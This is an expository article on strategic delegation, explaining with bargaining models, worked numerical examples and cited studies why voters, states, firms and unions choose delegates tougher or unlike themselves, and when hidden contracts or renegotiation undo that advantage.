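# Why voters and states choose representatives more hawkish or extreme than themselves

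## What it means to choose a representative unlike oneself

Strategic delegation means choosing a representative whose goals differ from one's own because that choice changes how others behave. Economists and political scientists study it wherever one party acts for another in dealings with a third, such as in wage talks, lawsuits, parliaments, treaty conferences and wars. They call the person, electorate or state being represented the principal, and the representative the delegate. In a wage dispute, the union's members are the principal and their negotiator is the delegate.

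A claim after a car accident shows how a moderate principal can gain from a less moderate delegate. Suppose a driver has a good claim for $5,000 against the man who hit her car, but going to court would cost her $4,000 in fees and lost working days. She would rather take $1,500 than sue. The other driver can work this out, so he has little reason to offer more. Suppose instead that her insurer pursues the claim. Court would cost the insurer just as much, so it too would do better to accept $1,500 if this were its only claim. But it has thousands of others, and a reputation for backing down would bring it low offers on all of them. It will therefore sue if offered $1,500, and an opponent who understands this will offer more. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave this example in *An Essay on Bargaining*, though the figures here are only illustrative.

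If the insurer passes the money on, the driver gains because her opponent knows he now faces an insurer readier to sue than she is. Her own attitude to litigation has not changed. If the opponent believed he was still dealing with her alone, he would not raise his offer.

### Three reasons for using a delegate

Most delegation has a simpler explanation, which is that the delegate has more skill, better information or cheaper time. A driver lets an insurer handle a claim, for example, because the insurer employs lawyers. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) lists these reasons among the standard explanations in economics. It also mentions a related one, that the power to decide can itself give the delegate an incentive.

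People also delegate to avoid blame. A firm close to insolvency may temporarily replace its chief executive with a chief restructuring officer, who has wide powers to make cuts and closures. He brings experience the firm lacks, and the staff direct much of their resentment at him instead of at the permanent managers who follow. Bartling and Fischbacher quote one consultancy that advertises this benefit.

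Strategic delegation differs from both because the principal picks the delegate for the effect on the other side, which will concede more, contribute more or attack less when facing this delegate than when facing the principal. The driver's insurer would serve this purpose even if its lawyers were no better than the one she could hire herself.

The kind of delegate a principal should want depends on why she is delegating. If she hires for skill, she wants someone who shares her goals, and any difference between them hurts her. Economists call such conflicts agency problems, as when an estate agent would rather sell this week than wait for a higher price. A principal who delegates strategically, however, wants a delegate whose goals differ from her own. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* contrasts the research on agency problems with the work after Schelling on how a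 delegate's contract commits the principal against a third party. It then considers a seller who must both give her intermediary a reason to work for her and gain an advantage over the buyer.

Real delegates usually serve several purposes, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why they were chosen. A town may elect a combative lawyer because she is good at the job, because she will take the blame for an unpopular closure, or because the neighbouring towns will give way to her. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone uses such a tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident.

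A delegate can change the other side's behaviour without binding the principal. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers who used a delegate got more, although the delegate could not serve as a commitment device.

### What each side gets from a bargain

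To say how much a delegate changes a deal, we need to work out what deal the principal would have reached alone. Schelling's example was a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the seller would not accept less than $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Schelling saw this as the difficulty, because whatever price they reach, at least one of them would have accepted a worse one, and the other knows it.

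The disagreement point is what each side gets if the bargaining ends without a deal. If a house sale falls through, the buyer keeps her money and the seller keeps his house.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 a rule that selects one deal from the whole range. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

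Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. If the house sells at price p, the buyer gains 20,000 − p and the seller gains p − 16,000. At $17,000 the gains are 3,000 and 1,000, and their product is 3 million. The product is also 3 million at $19,000. The solution is $18,000, where each side gains 2,000 and the product is largest, at 4 million.

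The disagreement point matters as much as the value of the house. If a second buyer makes a firm offer of $18,000, the seller can do no worse than that, and the solution rises to $19,000. In a note on Nash's treatment of threats, Schelling (1980, the later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*) similarly writes that the threat works by changing the payoffs if the two sides fail to agree.

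Schelling doubted solutions of this kind because they treat the two sides symmetrically and assume that each knows what the deal is worth to the other, whereas a real bargainer often knows only what it is worth to himself. The objection is fair, and the price of exactly $18,000 is not a forecast of what two people would agree on. Modellers use the formula because it gives a single answer, which moves in a sensible direction when one side's position changes. The formula uses the gains of whoever is bargaining, so a principal who sends a delegate with different goals changes the numbers that determine the deal.

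Sometimes the two sides do not bargain, and each acts while watching the other. What a delegate can achieve then depends on how the other side responds. Actions are strategic substitutes when more from one side makes it best for the other to do less. If one of two towns on a lake treats more of its sewage, the water improves and the second town has less reason to pay for treatment. Either town may therefore gain from a mayor who cares little about the lake, because the other town will then do more of the cleaning. Where actions reinforce each other, as when one shop's price cut leads its rival to cut too, the same reasoning can favour the opposite kind of delegate.

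### Why choosing a person means choosing goals

When the principal is an electorate, most models treat the median voter, who has half of the other voters on each side, as the one who chooses the delegate. Suppose a town has five voters, who want to spend 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 million dollars on parks. The median voter wants 5 million. That figure beats any higher one because the three voters who want 5 million or less prefer it, and it beats any lower one because the three who want 5 million or more prefer it.

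Anthony Downs applied this reasoning to elections in 1957. *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy* (Besley and Coate, 1995) describes his theory as one in which two parties care only about winning, announce policies and carry them out if elected. Both parties then announce the median voter's favourite policy. This result requires that policy varies along a single scale and that each voter likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. If voters care about two separate issues, generally no policy beats all others, and the theory makes no prediction.

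In Downs's theory, who the politicians are hardly matters, because they will do whatever they announced. Besley and Coate dropped that assumption. In their model, which Martin Osborne and Al Slivinski developed independently, politicians are citizens with their own policy preferences. Citizens first decide whether to stand for office, at some cost, and then everyone votes. The winner then chooses the policy he prefers, because nothing can compel him to do otherwise. A candidate who wants to spend 8 million on parks may promise to spend 5 million, but voters know that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is in office.

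This is the citizen-candidate assumption, and much of the work on strategic delegation by voters depends on it. If promises do not bind, voters can influence policy only by choosing a person whose own goals they want pursued. This also makes a delegate who really does want more useful, because a moderate who promises to be tough in negotiations will still be moderate when the time comes, and the other side expects it.

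It is a strong assumption that voters cannot hold representatives to their promises. A politician who hopes for re-election has some reason to keep his word, and parties have reputations to protect. Besley and Coate modeled a single election and acknowledged that repeated elections would raise questions of reputation. If voters can hold a representative to a promise, they can tell a moderate to act tough and have less need for someone who is tough by nature.

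### The benchmark: a winner who sets policy alone

Suppose the winner of the election sets policy alone, and the median voter in the town wants to spend 5 million. A mayor will spend the amount he or she prefers, so the median voter does best by electing someone who also wants to spend 5 million. In a vote between any two candidates, a majority will side with the one whose policy the median voter prefers. This case is the benchmark for the subject. The choice of a representative unlike the median voter needs an explanation, and strategic delegation is one of several.

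The supply of candidates can also produce a representative unlike the voters, even when the winner governs alone. Besley and Coate found stable contests between two candidates on opposite sides of the median, each with half the vote. In the town, the voters who want 2 and 8 million could run against each other. The median voter could also stand, but if the other four kept voting for the same candidates, she would get only her own vote and pay for a campaign that changed nothing. The town would then get a mayor far from its median, although nobody voted for him to influence an outsider.

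Strategic delegation requires that someone besides the winner have a say in the outcome. In *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections*, Klumpp (2010) models a legislature in which each district elects one representative. A representative drawn at random proposes a policy, and the existing policy stays in place unless a majority accepts the proposal. Suppose a voter wants a change of 5 units from the existing policy and expects members from other districts to push for 10. A representative who shares her goal will accept anything up to 10, since a change of 10 is no further from his ideal than no change at all. A representative who wants a change of only 3 will accept nothing above 6. If his vote is decisive, the others have to come down to 6, which is much closer to what she wants. The drawback is that if he is the one drawn to make the proposal, he will propose 3.

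The voter wants a change of 5 whoever represents her, but her ranking of representatives now depends on who else sits in the legislature. Klumpp finds that districts with similar preferences each elect their median voter, as in the benchmark. When districts differ enough, they elect people who want less change than most of their own constituents. In one of his examples, this leaves a majority of citizens in every district worse off than they would be with a different legislature, yet no district has reason to change its representative on its own.

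### How the research developed

In his 1956 article, Schelling described how a bargainer can gain an advantage by limiting his own freedom to concede, which he can do by hiring an agent, among other ways. In his 1960 book he went further, arguing that it may be rational to choose irrational partners or agents. By the 1980s economists had applied the idea in other fields. Bartling and Fischbacher cite 1985 work by John Vickers on competition between firms and by Kenneth Rogoff on inflation targeting. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam studied negotiators whose agreements must also win approval at home.

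From the 1990s onwards, a growing number of models treated the electorate as the principal, but they reached different conclusions about which kind of representative voters would choose. Harstad (2008) describes the conflict in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*. In work following Schelling, voters choose delegates who are less keen on a deal than they are, because such delegates can hold out for better terms. V. V. Chari, Larry Jones and Ramon Marimon argued in 1997 that voters would choose representatives who are keener on public spending than they are, because these are easier to bring into a winning coalition. In Harstad's own model either can happen, depending mainly on how large a majority the legislature requires. A representative unlike the voter may therefore be more or less hawkish, or more or less green, depending largely on the institution.

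The question has returned because people have begun to let AI systems negotiate for them. A user can give such a system its goals in a few lines of instruction instead of finding a person who already holds them. For example, a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can tell the system to bargain as though it were worth $17,000 to her. These models describe voters and states making the same choice.

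## How a tougher delegate wins a better bargain

A house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 gains little by announcing that she will stop at $16,000, because the seller knows she would pay more. Schelling's solution was for her to bind herself to the limit, for example by making a legally enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third party that she will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost her $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to her. If the seller can see the bet, he has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

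The bet gives the buyer no direct benefit and makes some of her options worse. It helps her because each side in a bargain concedes when it believes the other will not. Once the seller can see that the buyer is unable to concede, the seller must decide whether there will be a deal. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of a game theory book he had not read. He then saw it in practice continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

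Few buyers can find someone to take such a bet, but many can send an agent to bargain for them. Schelling described two ways that using an agent can make it harder to concede. A company's board can authorise its agent to pay up to $16,000 and then not meet again for months, so the agent can't offer more even if he badly wants the house. Or the principal can hand the matter to someone with different incentives, as the driver did with her insurer. Either way, the other side must know about the arrangement, and the principal must be unable to reverse it when the talks stall.

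Scholars dispute how well this describes real diplomacy. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's attachment to microeconomics and to an American view of the Cold War led him to misrepresent his own examples, the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam. This is a reason to be cautious about using the tactic to explain historical cases, but it does not affect the logic, which is easiest to check with a simple sale.

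### A worked example

Suppose a good is worth 100 to a buyer and 0 to its owner. Without a sale neither gains anything, so the Nash bargaining solution is the price p that maximises (100 − p) × p. That price is 50, and each side gains 50.

Now the buyer sends a delegate to whom the good is worth only 60. His gain replaces hers in the formula, so the price maximises (60 − p) × p, which gives 30. The buyer still values the good at 100, so she gains 70. Her delegate is no more skilful than she is, and he too splits the gain evenly with the seller, but he counts the total gain as 60 rather than 100.

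If the buyer's delegate values the good at v and the seller's delegate values it at c, they trade when v is at least c, and the price is

p = (v + c) / 2

Lowering v by one unit therefore lowers the price by half a unit. If the seller bargains for himself, so that c is 0, a delegate with a value of 20 pays 10, and one with a value of 2 pays 1. The buyer wants the least interested delegate who will still make a deal. If she sends someone who would not take the good even for free, there is no sale, and she loses the 50 she could have gained by bargaining for herself.

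A delegate can also be too eager for a deal. If he valued the item at 120, he would pay 60 to a seller who does his own bargaining. Schelling noted that some agents' rewards depend more on reaching an agreement than on its terms.

### When both sides send tough delegates

The seller can do the same by sending a delegate who places a high value on keeping the good. This table applies the formula to several pairs of delegates. It shows the gains to the principals, who still value the good at 100 and 0.

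| Value to buyer's delegate | Value to seller's delegate | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | no sale | 0 | 0 |

If the delegates value the good at 60 and 40, the price is back at 50 and neither principal has gained from delegating. But the range of prices both bargainers would accept has shrunk from 100 units to 20.

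Neither principal has reason to stop there. If the seller's delegate has a value of 40, the buyer does best with a delegate whose value is also 40, provided the two delegates still trade when they are indifferent, and the price is then 40. The seller can't do better either, because on both sides a tougher delegate would prevent the sale and a softer one would settle for a worse price. This pair of choices is an equilibrium, meaning that neither principal can gain by changing only its own choice.

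By the same reasoning, v = c = p is an equilibrium for every price p from 0 to 100. At a price of 10 the buyer gets nearly all the gain, and at 90 the seller does. The model doesn't determine which of these prices the two sides will reach. It also has equilibria without trade. Suppose the buyer's delegate puts no value on the good and the seller's delegate values it at 100. The buyer could get a sale only by sending someone who would pay 100, which would leave her with nothing. The seller could get one only by giving the good away. So neither changes delegate, and they forgo a sale worth 100 between them.

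Even in an equilibrium with trade, a small mistake in choosing a delegate can lose the sale. If the seller's delegate values the good at 40 and the buyer picks a delegate who values it at 39, they won't trade. Schelling described the same danger when two people bargain by post and their signed offers are binding. If their letters cross, each has committed himself before learning of the other's offer, and they cannot make a deal.

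Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied a model in which both sides choose negotiators before the bargaining starts. In his main case there is only one equilibrium, and neither side goes to the extreme in choosing a delegate. Unless the two parties have identical tastes, both send someone unlike themselves. One may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, describes Jones's model as a negotiation over two goods and reports that delegation never leaves both sides better off than representing themselves. With two goods, even successful talks are wasteful, because the delegates divide the goods to suit their own tastes and the principals may end up with a division that both would like to change.

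Jones also applied the argument to trade unions in *The Role of Negotiators in Union-Firm Bargaining* (1989). Jones argued that a union's leaders differ from its members because the members gain an advantage over the employer by giving authority to a negotiator whose aims are not theirs. Observers had usually attributed such differences to internal politics or irrationality. All these explanations predict the same gap, so a militant leader is not proof either that the members chose strategically or that they have lost control of their union.

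Pay disputes in New Jersey show that the benefit of using an expert agent can cancel out when both sides use one. From 1978 to 1995, when a town and its police or firefighters could not agree, an arbitrator normally had to choose one side's final offer without compromise. Ashenfelter and Dahl collected these cases in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*. Employers won 41% of cases when neither side used an expert agent, 71% when only the employer did and 19% when only the union did. When both sides did, employers won 45%, which is not statistically distinguishable from 41%.

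Each side thus did better with an agent whatever the other did, but both would have saved money if neither had hired one, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The share of cases in which both sides had agents rose from 31% in the first year to 82% by the end. The figures show that the advantage of hiring an agent can disappear once the other side hires one too. But most of these agents were lawyers hired for their skill, so this is not evidence that an agent with tougher goals gets better terms.

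### Competing firms

Owners face a related choice when they decide how to pay their managers, as John Vickers showed in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) let each of two owners reward a manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays extra for sales. The manager then produces more than would maximise profit at the rival's current output. The rival's manager knows this and cuts his own output because the extra supply lowers the price, which makes the quantities strategic substitutes. If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, the owners discourage sales instead. A manager who cares less about sales charges more, and the rival can then raise its price too.

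Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, give an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 60 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. If one owner adds a suitable bonus for sales, his firm makes 28 units and earns about 450, while the rival makes 16 and earns about 260. If both owners add the bonus, each firm makes 24 units and earns about 290. Each owner gains by offering the bonus whatever the other does, but both earn less than if neither had offered it. In the laboratory, owners seldom chose it. Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017), in *The Bargaining–sales‐delegation Game*, find that the bonus can also disappear when managers bargain over their pay instead of accepting a contract dictated by the owner.

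### When toughness pays

In the buyer and seller example, if the talks fail there is no sale, and the delegates have nothing left to decide. But if two countries negotiating over pollution fail to agree, each must still decide how much to cut. Segendorff studied how much it matters who makes that decision.

In his model, each of two nations divides one unit of resources between something only its own citizens enjoy, such as health care, and something both nations enjoy, such as lower carbon emissions. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares they devote to the common good. The well-being of a citizen of nation 1 is

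x₁ + x₂ + θ ln(1 − x₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm and θ measures how much she cares about the private good. Left to herself, she would devote 1 − θ to the common good. The table gives Segendorff's results when the principal in each nation has a θ of 0.2.

| Arrangement | θ of the person bargaining | Share for the common good | Each principal's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals bargain in person | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
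| Delegates bargain; principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| No bargaining | – | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Delegates bargain and decide if talks fail | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

If the principals decide what their nations will do should the talks fail, they send delegates who care somewhat less about the common good than they do. The agreement is worse than the one they would have reached in person, but still better than no agreement. If the delegates make that decision, the principals choose delegates who care much less about the common good. A delegate with a θ of 0.5 would devote only 0.5 to the common good if the talks failed, compared with 0.8 for his principal. The other nation would then be worse off without a deal, so its delegate concedes more. When both nations do this, their delegates agree on 0.75 each, which is less than either nation would have provided without talks.

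Both principals would therefore be better off if their delegates had limited authority, but they may not choose to limit it. In a companion chapter, Segendorff lets each principal decide how much authority to give. In equilibrium, they choose delegates with little interest in the common good and give them full authority. He acknowledges that his results depend on the formula he uses for well-being, and the model does not include voting.

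The benefit of a tougher delegate also depends on whether the sides can divide the gains. In one of Schelling's examples, a drainage ditch costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two neighbours. If they split the cost equally, each gains $300. If one neighbour sends a delegate to whom the ditch is worth only $600, then under the Nash solution that neighbour pays $400 and the other pays $600. The ditch is still worth $800 to the neighbour who sent the delegate, so she gains $400, while the other gains $200. A somewhat tougher delegate gets a somewhat better deal because the neighbours can divide the cost in any proportion.

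Schelling contrasted this with the job of scoutmaster, which takes one person ten hours a week and cannot be shared. Two neighbours each value having a scout troop at eight hours of work a week. Unless one can compensate the other, neither will take the job, so a tougher delegate has no deal to improve. If the job took only six hours, either neighbour would do it rather than lose the troop. One of them could then get the troop without doing any work by sending a delegate who would let it close. If both sent such delegates, there would be no troop.

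Compensation can be a concession on another subject instead of money. Schelling imagined two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If they discuss each project separately, A will never pay, so B pays for both, gaining 2 in total while A gains 4. If B can link the projects, he can threaten to abandon both unless A pays for one. A then gains only 1 and B gains 5. A therefore does better with a delegate who has no authority to negotiate over both projects together, and in this case the narrow mandate has the same effect as tough goals.

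In legislatures, too, the reward for choosing a reluctant delegate depends on whether districts can pay one another. In Harstad's model they can, so under a rule that requires a large majority, a district with a reluctant delegate gets a lower tax or a larger transfer. Klumpp's model has no such payments, and the reward is a policy closer to what the voter wants.

The choice of delegate also depends on what each side knows. In *Strategic Delegation and Centralised Climate Policy* (2017), principals have a reason to choose delegates unlike themselves only because the other country can observe the delegates' preferences. The choice also changes if a principal is unsure whom the other side will send. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example knows only that the seller's delegate will value the good at somewhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. If she sends a delegate with a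 value of 50, half the negotiations fail. The average price in the others is 47.5, so her expected gain is about 26. A delegate with a value of 60 always reaches a deal, at an average price of 55. Her expected gain is then 45, so she should choose this softer delegate.

*Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a principal who does not know what an agreement would cost and can send a biased agent who does. The agent can help her, but in some equilibria the two sides waste time before they agree. Delay can also occur in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), where a bargainer can concede but loses something by doing so. If the bargainers are familiar with each other, however, they agree at once, even though both have tried to commit themselves.

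## When a delegate's toughness does not bind: secret instructions and renegotiation

Schelling saw that a tough delegate helps only if the other side knows about him and the principal can't overrule him when the talks stall. In the buyer and seller example, the delegate who valued the good at 60 paid 30. A seller who thought the delegate valued it at 100 would have held out for 50, and the delegate would have paid that.

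A delegate's goals or instructions are observable if the other side can see and verify them. The principal can overrule her delegate through renegotiation, in which the two agree on new instructions during the talks.

### Instructions the other side cannot see

Most contracts between principals and delegates are private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that under standard conditions such contracts cannot commit a principal.

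A small game in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) helps to show why. A proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, she would accept either offer, so he makes the low one.

Now the responder can hire a delegate to answer the proposer for her. A tough contract pays the delegate only if he refuses the low offer or accepts the high one. A weak contract pays him for accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder signs the tough one and gets the high offer.

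If the proposer can't read the delegate's contract, his offer can't depend on which one the principal signed. She should then choose the contract under which her delegate responds best to the offer she expects. If she expects the low offer of $1, she signs the weak contract, because a delegate with the tough one would turn the $1 down. The proposer can work this out, so he makes the low offer. The principal has then paid a fee to get the $1 she would have got without a delegate, so she does better not to hire one.

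Secrecy is just as damaging in Huck and colleagues' example of two competing firms, where an open sales bonus paid off because the rival cut its output. If an owner gives the same bonus secretly, the rival still makes 20 units while the owner's manager makes 26. The price falls to 14, and the firm earns 364 instead of the 400 it would earn without a bonus.

Game theorists call the kind of equilibrium in the buyer and seller example a Nash equilibrium. In general, a game played through delegates with hidden contracts has the same Nash equilibria as the game without delegates. If the original game has only one Nash equilibrium, as the competition between the two firms does, delegating with hidden contracts does not change it. Koçkesen and Ok accept that this creates severe difficulties for the well-known results on sales bonuses, which assume that rivals can see the contracts.

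Katz's result holds only if everyone knows that some contract fully solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal includes only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may also serve as a commitment. For example, a rival may not know a sales manager's exact contract but may know that firms in the trade have to pay commission to get any work done. That rival will expect the manager to sell hard.

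### When a hidden delegate can still matter

The game with two offers has another Nash equilibrium. If the proposer expects the tough contract, he makes the high offer and the delegate accepts it. The responder has no reason to switch to the weak contract, because a delegate with that contract would also accept the high offer. She loses nothing by telling the delegate to refuse $1, since the proposer never offers it. She could not credibly make this threat in person, because she would accept $1 if he offered it.

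The outcome therefore depends on how likely the proposer thinks it is that the delegate's contract is weak. A low offer brings him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer brings him $1 either way. He should make the high offer if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should rule out the weak contract. A responder who wanted to accept $1 could have done so herself and saved the delegate's fee. By hiring someone, she shows that she expects to do better. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. If the proposer reasons this way and delegates are cheap enough, the responder hires one and gets the high offer, even though no outsider can read the contract.

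This argument depends on the proposer inferring the delegate's instructions from the responder's decision to hire him. Koçkesen and Ok themselves note that an experiment with a similar game gave mixed evidence for forward induction. The proposer may also think that the responder hired a lawyer because she was busy or wanted expert help, and then he can infer little about the lawyer's instructions. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, responders who used an unobserved delegate ended up with less, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tougher offers.

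Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also found situations in which a hidden delegate helps, even when the players could have played for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal tells the delegate exactly what to do or sets his pay and lets him choose, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the other side is to discover the arrangement. With repetition, for example, a proposer could learn from earlier refusals.

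In the game with two offers, suppose the proposer sees the contract with probability q and makes the low offer whenever he does not see it. The weak contract always brings the responder $1. The tough one brings her $5 when he sees it and nothing otherwise, or $5q on average, so she should choose it if q is above one fifth. A proposer who knows this should then make the high offer even when he does not see the contract.

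This calculation assumes that the proposer either sees the contract correctly or not at all. Unreliable information may be worth much less. Huck and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Kyle Bagwell that any error in observing the first mover's choice removes the advantage of moving first. An observer who is already sure what the first mover has done will treat any surprising evidence as an error, so the first mover gains nothing by doing something else.

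Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the effect of visibility directly, though without delegates. Pairs divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version the responder chose the smallest amount she would accept, and the proposer made his offer without knowing it. In the other he saw her minimum first, and she could not lower it afterwards. If both care only about money, revealing the minimum should raise her share from nothing to 10 euros, but responders with a visible minimum asked for only about half of the 12 euros or slightly more. In later rounds almost all of these pairs reached a deal, while pairs with a hidden minimum still often failed.

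### Rewriting the instructions during the talks

Even a contract that everyone can read may fail to commit the principal. Suppose the proposer knows that the responder has signed the tough contract, but still makes the low offer of $1. The contract pays the delegate 20 cents for refusing, so if he refuses, the responder loses the $1 and owes him 20 cents. She can instead offer him 30 cents to accept, which leaves her with 70 cents. Both prefer this to the original contract, so they replace it. The proposer makes the low offer because he foresees this.

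Koçkesen and Ok conclude that a contract cannot serve as a commitment if renegotiation costs nothing and the principal and delegate always know the same things. This holds whether or not the other side can see the contract. The commitment can survive if the principal cannot reach her delegate, as may happen when he negotiates behind closed doors, or if renegotiation is expensive. If a new contract would cost the responder $1 or more, she gains nothing by writing one to let her delegate accept a $1 offer.

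In many negotiations, the main drawback of changing a delegate's instructions is the delay. Bester and Sákovics (2000), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, model a seller who can bargain with a buyer in person or through an intermediary. The intermediary can break off the talks to renegotiate his own contract. Because this takes time, the original contract remains partly binding, and delegation always benefits the seller when the players are patient enough. This is a little surprising, since patient players lose little by waiting. The seller gains less in markets where search is more efficient.

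Private information can also protect a commitment. According to Koçkesen and Ok, Mathias Dewatripont showed in 1988 that a publicly announced but renegotiable contract may still commit the principal if she and the delegate have different information when they sign. Bernard Caillaud and colleagues reached a similar result in 1995.

Private information can make renegotiation harder. Suppose the delegate in the game with two offers would lose other clients if he gave in. He knows how much this would cost him, but the responder does not. She thinks there is a 15% chance that it would cost him 20 cents and an 85% chance that it would cost him 95 cents. After a low offer, she can make him one proposal to change his mind. If she proposes to pay him 95 cents, he will certainly accept, but she keeps only 5 cents of the $1. If she proposes 20 cents, he will accept only 15% of the time, but she then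 keeps 80 cents, so she gets 12 cents on average. She therefore proposes 20 cents, and the delegate usually stands firm. A low offer now brings the proposer only 75 cents on average, so he prefers the $1 from the high offer.

This illustration goes further than the two published results, whose models allow the principal and the delegate to renegotiate before the other side acts, but not after it has made an offer. Koçkesen and Ok regard this as a serious restriction when the two sides take turns, because the principal is most tempted to give way after receiving an offer.

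### Visible instructions can also support cooperation

A visible contract can make cooperation possible, as well as help the principal take more from the other side. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which players act through delegates whose contracts everyone knows, and showed that every Pareto optimal outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. The two firms, for instance, could use delegates to restrain their competition and earn more at their customers' expense.

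In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, where each is tempted to be aggressive although both would gain from cooperating. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types.

If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle amicably. If the husband switches to a tough lawyer, his wife's lawyer becomes aggressive too, and he loses the benefit of cooperation without gaining an advantage. If his wife has a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer will fight for him as aggressively as a tough one would. A flexible lawyer is therefore never the worse choice. This depends on each lawyer being able to tell whether the other is flexible or tough. The husband could exploit his wife's cooperation if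 his tough lawyer could pass for a flexible one.

Conditional instructions also have to fit together. If both sides promise to do whatever the other does, they may both cooperate or both be aggressive, and the promises don't determine which. If one side promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* questions the common intuition that players will cooperate just because they can see each other's strategies. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each device respond to the other side's device rather than to its eventual action. They mention a 2004 model by Tennenholtz in which the devices are computer programs that read each other before they play.

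Two players with suitable devices can reach any outcome that gives each at least as much as he could guarantee himself. Cooperation is only one of these outcomes, so visibility makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it.

### How elected representatives fare on these tests

Outsiders can usually learn a good deal about an elected representative. A foreign government can look up how he voted on earlier treaties and whether he ever gave up an office rather than compromise. It can't see what he has privately promised his party or how he will weigh a particular offer, so it is in much the same position as the proposer who knows that he faces a delegate but can't read the contract. However, Koçkesen and Ok's proposer can infer that the delegate is tough from the decision to use one. The foreign government can't infer this about a representative, because a district has to elect somebody.

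Campaign speeches are weaker evidence than a record. The other side should largely ignore a candidate's promise to walk out of the talks if he loses nothing by making it and, as in the citizen-candidate model, nobody can hold him to it. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an experiment with a similar problem. Proposers could claim that a third party had decided how to divide the money, and responders could not check. A significant number of proposers decided themselves and claimed to have delegated the decision.

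Voters who choose tough representatives to influence outsiders should prefer a candidate with a long record of refusing deals to a newcomer who only sounds tough. If they are just as willing to choose the newcomer, they may just like tough talk.

A fixed term makes it hard for voters to replace their leader halfway through a negotiation. Suppose a country would gain 100 from a treaty, but its elected leader thinks the treaty is worth only 60. If the other side demands 70, the median voter would accept but the leader would refuse. The other side then has to lower its demand or wait for the next election. Tough representatives should therefore be most useful early in a term, and less useful where voters can recall them or a parliament can dismiss the government at any time.

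But a leader who wants to be re-elected may give way without being replaced. If he follows the polls, he will accept the demand for 70 once he sees that voters want him to. Their wish to settle then undoes the commitment, much as a new contract would. Voters who want a representative to hold out should prefer one who opposes the deal out of conviction or who does not intend to stand again.

The example of the divorce lawyers suggests that when both electorates can reliably judge the other side's representative, each may do best with someone known to cooperate with a cooperative counterpart and resist an aggressive one. But the same voters could have reason to choose a hardliner if the other side cannot respond in kind.

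## Negotiators whose agreements must be ratified at home

A leader who follows the polls may give way once his voters want to settle. He can hold out more easily if others must approve the deal. American presidents negotiate treaties, for example, but two thirds of the Senate must approve them. Putnam (1988) recounts in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that during the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the new treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

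A negotiator whose agreements must be ratified at home is constrained by what others will accept, even if he isn't a tough delegate himself. The buyer's delegate in the earlier example paid less because he himself placed a low value on the good. An American president may want a treaty as much as the median voter does, or more, but the Senate can still reject it. A domestic body with this power is called a ratifier. Its veto avoids two weaknesses of a delegate's private contract, because foreign governments can read a constitution and a president can't rewrite it when talks stall.

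### The two-level game

Putnam describes such negotiations as a game played at two levels. At the first, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each takes it home, where the people whose support he needs accept or reject it. They can't amend it without reopening the talks. In practice the two levels overlap, since a negotiator who expects rejection won't sign.

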